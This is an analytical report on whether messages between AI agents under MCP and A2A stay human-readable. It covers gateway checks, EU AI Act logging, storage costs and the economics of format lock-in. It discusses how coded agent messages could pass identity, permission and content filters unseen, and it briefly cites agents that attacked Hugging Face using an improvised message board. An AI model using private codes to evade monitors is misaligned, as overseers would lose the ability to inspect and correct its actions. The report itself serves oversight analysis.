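Google's product performs the identity, access and destination checks itself and uses a service called Model Armor for the screening check. Step 4's use of headers follows from MCP's July 2026 rules, so any company can build a gateway that does the same.

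What a gateway can decide depends on how much of the message it reads:

| The shop's rule | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|
| Only support agents may issue refunds | The agent's identity and the tool name in the header |
| No refund may exceed $500 | The `amount` and `unit` arguments in the body |
| No card numbers may leave the company | All of the text, and a pattern to search for |
| No hidden instructions may reach the model | All of the text, and a model trained to recognise them |
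| Refund only orders that didn't arrive | The shop's delivery records, because the call doesn't contain the answer |

The gateway can apply the first rule without opening the body. To apply the second, it compares a number with a limit, using the tool's schema to find the number and its type. Neither rule requires a person to read the call. But the gateway can't detect that the agent chose the wrong customer, or that a refund of $48 should have been 48 cents.

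A2A gives a gateway less information. When StoreBuyer contacts BrightSupply, the web address ends in `message:send` and a header gives the A2A version. The gateway can check that BrightSupply is an approved partner, that the access token is valid and that the message contains no forbidden file types. It can't tell from these fields whether StoreBuyer is asking for a price or placing an order, because A2A requests don't name a skill. To block orders above €1,000, the gateway would need either a data format both companies had agreed on or a language model to read the text.

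The binding also affects what the gateway can inspect. The gateway needs the public definition file to read gRPC messages. If a message is end-to-end encrypted and the gateway doesn't have the keys, it can check little beyond the sender and the destination.

### What companies that buy agents want

Evidence about buyers comes mostly from the companies that sell to them. In *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Anthropic says that using its office agent across an organisation "requires governance and visibility for admin teams". It added controls such as permissions for different groups of staff, spending limits and usage statistics. For Google's agent-building tool, *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists agent identities, access management, auditing and human approval.

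O'Donnell (2026), an industry analyst, argues in *Google is assembling the pieces for enterprise AI agents* that companies are unlikely to use agents widely without such functions. A few skilled employees can keep track of their own agents, but nobody can informally track thousands of agents across many departments. His argument is plausible, though he doesn't report a survey of buyers or any contracts lost for lack of an audit log.

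Google included access controls and audit logging when it launched managed MCP servers for its BigQuery database and other cloud services in December 2025, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud offers managed MCP servers for BigQuery*. Vendors wouldn't keep building these features if they expected customers to ignore them, so the products are indirect evidence of demand for inspection. They are weaker evidence of demand for readable messages, because an administrator can use permissions, spending limits and usage statistics without reading any.

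MCP leaves much of this to its users. Aptible, which sells hosting and security services, points out in *the mcp security problem* that the specification doesn't define how an organisation should log tool calls for an audit. Two companies that both keep logs, as MCP recommends, can therefore have records with nothing in common. Cloudflare, which sells gateways, recommends remote MCP servers partly because they form a boundary between agents and company data where an administrator can see what happens. An administrator could also see this if the messages were in a binary format, provided the gateway had the format's definitions.

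### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty to keep logs. The duty applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants, judge whether someone can get a loan or control critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect major changes to the system and monitor how it works in use.

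Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires its logs to include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

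Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and passes its choices to a second agent that arranges interviews. A log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2028-01-12T10:04:00Z",
  "event": "application_ranked",
  "application": "A-77",
  "rank": 41,
  "model_version": "5.2",
  "sent_to": "interview-agent"
}
```

This entry helps an employer trace the decision, but it doesn't contain the message the first agent sent to the second. The Act has no article on messages between agents, so it neither requires nor forbids a private code for them.

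Other articles of the Act come closer to requiring understandable text. Providers must explain, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the logs. Human supervisors must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and the Act mentions interpretation tools as one way to help them do so. An employer could argue that agents may exchange messages in code if a reliable translator is provided. That argument would be weaker if the translator sometimes gave a wrong reason for rejecting an applicant, because people affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role.

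None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even after they start, StoreBuyer would probably have no logging duty under the Act, since ordering light bulbs isn't a high-risk use.

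In the United States, official work on agents has so far been limited to voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and security research. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify agents, control their access, and link their actions to a person's authorisation through logs that are hard to alter. Those questions concern who acted and with what permission, which a company could show with structured records alone.

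Neither the AI Act nor this NIST work requires agents to write to each other in language people can understand. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues suggest that agents explain any compact message in readable text. This is the closest thing to such a requirement, but it has no legal force.

### Confidentiality, data protection and cost

Companies that want to inspect their own agents often don't want anyone else to. Google Workspace customers can use client-side encryption and hold the keys themselves, which can prevent even Google from reading sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026). Google expanded this option the same month it announced its rule for agents. New test versions let teams edit encrypted documents together and let administrators encrypt sensitive files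 automatically, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The two policies can conflict. Without the key, a Google server can't search a document for card numbers or pass its text to an agent. Google plans to build on client-side encryption so that customers can keep chosen files away from outside agents. This avoids the conflict by giving the agents nothing to inspect.

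Data protection law also discourages companies from keeping full records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company should collect only the personal data it needs and delete it when it no longer needs it. A complete log of a support agent's messages would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A shop could save the tool name, time and amount of every refund and delete the text after 30 days, but an auditor who arrived three months later couldn't read the messages. If the shop also kept a hash of each deleted message, it could check whether a copy the customer later produced had been changed.

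However, these rules don't favour private formats. A company can search text for a customer's name and delete the passages that contain it, but it would have trouble doing the same with a KV cache. The 30-day limit in Google's addendum covers embeddings, so at least one platform already restricts how long developers may keep numbers computed from its customers' data.

Storage costs favour text as well, at least when the company has to keep the content. Take 5,000 messages a day of 1,000 tokens each, using the sizes given earlier for text and for Qwen3-8B's full cache, and keep them for six months:

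```text
Text:      5,000 × 4 KB   = 20 MB a day,   or about 3.7 GB in 183 days
KV cache:  5,000 × 147 MB = 735 GB a day,  or about 135 TB in 183 days
```

The text would fit on a cheap memory stick. The company could save only a hash of each cache, but then nobody could examine the contents later. Google's new charges don't give developers a reason to use shorthand either, because Google counts requests rather than characters, which encourages developers to make fewer calls and put more into each one.

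People's time is the larger expense. If a manager at the shop spent ten seconds on each of the day's 5,000 calls, reading them would take almost 14 hours. Companies therefore have a strong reason to buy automated checks for routine traffic and leave a few important decisions to people.

### Checks by software and understanding by people

The table compares the main demands in this section. It assumes that two agents keep every standard field in order but write "q7 vex 11-4" in the text:

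| Demand | Who makes it | Could the coded message pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent identifies itself | Google | Yes |
| The action fits the agent's permissions | Google and other sellers of agent controls | Yes |
| The text contains no forbidden data | Companies that set DLP rules | Usually, even if the code stands for forbidden data |
| The user approves an important action | Google, for Workspace | Yes, but the user couldn't make an informed choice |
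| The system records events | The AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes |
| A supervisor can interpret the output | The AI Act, for high-risk systems | Only with a reliable translator, if the message is part of the output |
| The message has a readable explanation | Reid and colleagues, as a recommendation | No |

Most of the binding requirements concern identity, permission and records, which software can check from a message's envelope and structured arguments. These requirements encourage standard fields and schemas but do little to keep the free text understandable.

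Content screening may encourage readable messages more than its designers intended. A DLP rule can recognise a card number only if it appears in a format the rule covers, and a service like Model Armor can recognise a malicious instruction only if it resembles language the service was built to handle. A company that depends on these filters therefore has a practical reason to ban messages in a private code, even if none of its staff read them. It could instead add the code's rules to the filter, but it would have to update the filter whenever the agents changed the code.

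## Does wide adoption lock in readable messages?

Companies that screen their agents' traffic have a reason to keep it readable. Wide adoption of MCP and A2A might add another by making readable messages hard to abandon, even for a company that would prefer something else. Economists call this lock-in, when each user would lose more than they gain by leaving a standard, even if a better one exists. Lock-in can last for decades, but it can also preserve a code that few people can read.

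### How lock-in arises

The best-known example of lock-in is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY layout survived because typists learned the layout employers had, and employers bought the layout typists knew. He believed the later Dvorak layout was faster, but neither side could gain by switching alone.

David named three conditions for this kind of outcome. *Path Dependence* illustrates such an outcome with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

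| Condition | Railways | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The parts have to fit together | A train can continue onto another company's line only if the gauge matches | A client can use a server only if both support the same messages |
| A common choice becomes more useful as more people make it | Every new line with the same gauge adds destinations | Every new server makes existing clients more useful |
| Investments are hard to reverse | Companies have to move rails and rebuild trains | Developers have to update software |

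MCP clearly meets the first two conditions. In *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026), Tom Moor of the software company Linear says his team built one server that works with whatever AI client a customer uses. MCP meets the third condition less well, because developers can update software far more cheaply than a railway can move its tracks.

In 1985, the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro described a related problem, network externalities. Each person who joins a telephone network makes it more valuable to everyone else, but usually considers only their own benefit when deciding whether to join. In the same way, a company that replaces text with a private code may ignore the loss to an outside auditor who can no longer read its messages.

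Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how an early lead becomes permanent. Adopters choose between two technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose developers arrive one at a time, and some prefer text while others prefer a compact code. If *T* earlier developers chose text and *C* chose the code, the value of each choice might be:

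```text
                                  Text      Compact code
Developer who prefers text        10 + T    4 + C
Developer who prefers the code    4 + T     10 + C
```

A developer who prefers the code will choose text once text leads by more than six adopters, because 4 + *T* is then greater than 10 + *C*. From that point everyone chooses text, so its lead keeps growing. If most of the early adopters had preferred the code, everyone would have ended up choosing the code.

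These numbers are invented, but the result matches Arthur's conclusion that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best. He found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to undo the lock-in. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, adds that no one can predict which technology will win from supply and demand alone. Text's lead among AI agents was less accidental, since language models could already read and write it.

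Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that harmful lock-in is rare. They found the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's speed weak, and pointed out that its inventor had probably been involved in the US Navy tests that favoured it. They also argued that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can usually profit by arranging the switch. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also concludes that QWERTY and its foreign versions were efficient solutions to their users' needs.

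This objection applies more strongly to messages than to keyboards. Typists and employers had to switch together, but two companies can agree on a private format between themselves and keep MCP for everyone else. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, companies will send readable text only while it suits them. Regulators and auditors also benefit from readable text, but they don't choose the format.

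### What happened to earlier formats

HTTP/1.1, the version of the web's protocol that became standard in the 1990s, sends requests as lines of text:

```http
GET /prices HTTP/1.1
Host: brightsupply.example
```

HTTP/2, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2015, sends the same request in binary. A table in the standard assigns the number 2 to the method `GET`, so this part of the request takes one byte. The request still means the same thing, and any JSON in its body can stay as it was. Web developers can still read requests because their browsers translate them back into text.

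HTTP/1.1 was one of the most widely used formats in the world, but that didn't prevent the change to HTTP/2. A browser and a server agree on a version when they connect, and can fall back to HTTP/1.1 if either doesn't support HTTP/2. Browser makers and the developers of popular server software did most of the work, so website owners didn't have to rewrite their pages.

An agent protocol's envelope could become binary in the same way without changing the payload. The Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap includes a small step in this direction. A server on the user's own computer currently exchanges lines of JSON with the client, and the maintainers believe they can use HTTP/2 instead. That would put binary labels around the messages, but the JSON inside could stay the same.

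In the early 2000s, many companies connected their software through SOAP, a protocol that Microsoft and IBM supported. Its messages were in XML, a text format that labels each value at both ends. Web developers gradually moved to JSON, which was shorter and easier to use in a browser:

```text
XML:   <product><sku>LED-9W</sku><quantity>400</quantity></product>
JSON:  {"sku": "LED-9W", "quantity": 400}
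```

Each company could make this change on its own by offering JSON alongside XML and later dropping XML, as Twitter did in 2013. The new format replaced the envelope and changed how developers wrote the payload, but names such as `sku` could keep their meaning. SOAP lost most new projects despite being widely adopted, and the messages stayed readable only because developers switched to another text format.

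Electronic data interchange (EDI) has lasted much longer. An American committee began work in 1979 on X12, a family of EDI formats that retailers and suppliers still use for orders and invoices. In X12, an order for 400 bulbs at 2.35 each might contain this line:

```text
PO1*1*400*EA*2.35**VP*LED-9W~
```

`EA` means "each", and `VP` means the supplier's part number comes next. The software identifies 400 as the quantity by its position. In the late 1990s many people expected XML to replace EDI, but large retailers had thousands of suppliers whose systems already used the old codes. Both the envelope and the payload survived because changing either one meant work for both sender and receiver.

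EDI is the clearest case of lock-in among these formats, and it preserved a code that most people can't read without a manual. Saving characters made sense because networks often charged by message length, much as model providers now charge by the token. Lock-in could also preserve a shorthand like "q7 vex" if agents at many companies adopted it before anyone objected.

### How hard was it to change MCP?

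The July 2026 revision of MCP is a recent test of how easily developers can replace a widely used format. The maintainers removed sessions and the opening handshake only eight months after the previous release, although MCP's design principles describe removing anything from the specification as "nearly impossible", according to its deprecation policy. Anthropic counts the revision as the protocol's fifth release, about 20 months after the first.

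They limited the disruption by letting the old and new versions work together, so the specification's release didn't switch anything off. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the test versions of the SDKs, a new client falls back to the old handshake when it reaches an old server. A server built with the new Python SDK accepts both versions at the same address.

Somebody still had to do the work, and the cost varied widely:

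| Who | Cost of the change |
|---|---|
| SDK maintainers | Writing new SDKs that also support the old protocol, and fixing bugs in the old SDKs |
| Developers of simple lookup servers | Modest updates |
| Developers of servers that depend on sessions | Redesigning how the server keeps its data, and possibly running two versions during the move |
| Gateway operators | New rules, if their gateways used session identifiers to route messages |
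| Developers of servers that use sampling | Eventually, an account with a model provider and the bills that come with it |
| People who use AI applications | Usually nothing they would notice |

The Agentic AI Foundation expected most lookup servers to need only modest updates. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement acknowledges "some migration cost", especially for developers whose software depended on session identifiers. Carey suggests that those developers run both versions side by side, move features to the new one and let existing sessions finish before shutting down the old one. Sentry moved to the new version before the specification was final, and its co-founder told Carey that nothing broke in live use.

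Some who wanted the change had different interests from those who paid for it. According to Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* (2026), the company "led the charge" because sessions prevented it from running MCP at the scale it needed. Small companies may benefit too. PPC Land (2026), which covers advertising, expects lower running costs to matter most to smaller publishers and suppliers with few engineers.

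The revision suggests that wide adoption can make an envelope easier to replace if most developers use the same few SDKs. The SDK maintainers do much of the work once, and other developers get the change as an update. The maintainers could introduce a binary envelope the same way, and developers who never look at the raw messages might not notice. The roadmap also includes an experiment to generate an SDK from the specification, partly using AI models. If that works, future changes could take even less work.

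However, the maintainers replaced one JSON format with another. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate gives a before-and-after example, and both versions contain the same call to `search` for "otters". An SDK update can change the labels around that call, but it can't make thousands of independent servers recognize a private code word for "otters". The revision is therefore good evidence about whether the format around a call can change, but weak evidence about whether the contents could become unreadable.

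Old features can also linger. The project first described HTTP+SSE, an older way of carrying messages, as deprecated, and more than a year later developers were still asking when it would disappear. Without shared usage data, nobody can say how much traffic has moved to the July version.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and expect developers to adopt future versions without rewriting the same code again. But they will have regular opportunities to change the format, because they will publish a new specification every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027, according to the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The roadmap for that period includes a redesign of tool results, because developers disagree about how to use the separate text and data fields.

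### When would a private format pay?

A calculation shows why a company might abandon text for its own agents but keep it for its partners. Suppose, using invented figures, that a private format saves 0.2 cents a message but costs $200,000 a year for each partner, including testing and updates.

```text
Break-even volume = yearly cost per partner / saving per message
                  = $200,000 / $0.002
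                  = 100,000,000 messages a year
```

This is about 274,000 messages a day with a single partner. Messages to other partners don't count toward the total, because each partner needs its own version of the format. Inside one company, the same format can serve every agent:

| Use of the private format | Messages a year | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, 5,000 messages a day | 1.8 million | $3,650 | $200,000 |
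| 50 suppliers, 2 million messages each | 100 million | $200,000 | $10 million |
| One company's own agents | 100 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| One company's own agents, with more traffic | 1 billion | $2 million | $200,000 |

A company with 10,000 agents would break even if each sent about 28 messages a day. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident sent about 70,000 messages and files in six days. That rate equals 4.3 million a year, and they would have needed to send about 23 times as many to justify the format.

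The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| The saving falls to 0.1 cents because tokens become cheaper | 200 million |
| Translating and auditing the private format costs another $500,000 a year | 350 million |
| AI agents build and maintain the format for $2,000 a year | 1 million |

Saving 0.2 cents a message would also be hard. At the earlier price of $3 per million tokens, 0.2 cents covers about 667 input tokens. Most orders for light bulbs are shorter than that, so abbreviating them couldn't save enough. The messages would have to be long, or the format would have to reduce the model's other processing, as latent communication can. The calculation also leaves out gains in speed or accuracy, which could matter more to a company than the cost of tokens.

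The assumption about the cost of building a format may be the one most likely to fail. In the Agora experiment, two agents negotiated a format and wrote the programs for it for about four cents. A real company would spend more on testing and security, but if agents can do most of this work, partners will find it much easier to leave a common standard. They may still choose a readable format, since Agora's agents settled on clearly labelled JSON.

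Pairs of very large companies could also reach the threshold. Huawei's phone assistant and Tencent's WeChat have enough users that they might exchange 274,000 messages a day, though nobody has published the number. If a private format saved the two companies more than it cost, they could share the gain and leave everyone else on A2A, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

### Will adoption keep the whole message readable?

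The most optimistic position is that MCP and A2A have made readable messaging permanent. The best support for it comes from exchanges between systems that haven't worked together before. A weather server that accepts "New York" can serve any client, and an agent can contact a new supplier in plain English without first arranging a code. Plain language also has its own network effects, because almost every language model and potential partner can already use it.

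Developers can adopt a protocol without adopting all the features that help people. MCP has optional labels that show who a piece of content is for and how important it is. According to MCP's roadmap, most developers haven't adopted these labels and may not know why they exist. The maintainers are considering deprecating them if they aren't useful.

Wide use did not protect HTTP or SOAP from replacement, which also counts against this position. Adoption gives companies that don't know each other a strong reason to write plainly, but that reason becomes much weaker once two partners exchange enough messages to justify their own format.

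### Will it keep only the envelope?

A more cautious position is that adoption preserves the standard fields while the content becomes private. Neither MCP nor A2A would prevent this, and something similar has happened on the web. To make pages load faster, many developers run their JavaScript code through a program that shortens names such as `totalPrice` to `a`. HTTP still carries the code and browsers still run it the same way, but people find it much harder to read.

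Agents can also send content outside the message. In a draft MCP extension from November 2026, a tool call contains a large file's identifier, type and size, while the file goes directly to storage. An MCP log would show that the agent sent a PDF but not its contents.

But receivers need readable content more often than this position implies. A browser runs a script the same way whether a variable is called `totalPrice` or `a`, but an agent that has never dealt with the sender depends on the words. The envelope is also less permanent than this position implies. HTTP/2 and MCP's July revision both changed the envelope but allowed the payload to stay the same. Adoption seems to preserve the need for some common envelope more than any particular version of it.

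### Will text survive only between companies?

The third position fits the break-even calculation best. Companies keep using text with each other because each new partner adds work, but they drop it internally, where one format can serve every agent. Google, for example, developed Protocol Buffers for its own systems while offering JSON in many of its public interfaces. Latent communication would strengthen this divide because it usually requires compatible models, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

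The agent platforms that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched in September 2026 already have this structure. AI Central describes MCP as the only part they have in common. OpenAI's service coordinates its own subagents, and Huawei connects its own processors through a proprietary link. Either company could change how its agents communicate internally without affecting its MCP connections. AI Central's account contains no evidence that either has stopped using text for internal communication.

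Whether agents need a common format depends more on who controls their software than on company boundaries. A shop might rent a sales agent from one supplier and an accounting agent from another. Both work for the shop, but they need a common format because different developers maintain them. When one developer controls all the agents inside a product, it could replace the text they exchange with something else while customers still send and receive plain English.

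"Disappears" is still too strong a prediction. Companies need to find out why their own agents failed, and text makes that easier. Many also rent closed models, which makes latent communication impractical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran inside OpenAI's systems, and no protocol required them to write readable messages on their improvised board. They still used mostly English, with some abbreviations, which suggests that their training kept them close to ordinary language without lock-in. If a developer instead trained its agents to communicate in a private code, its use of MCP with other companies would not stop them.
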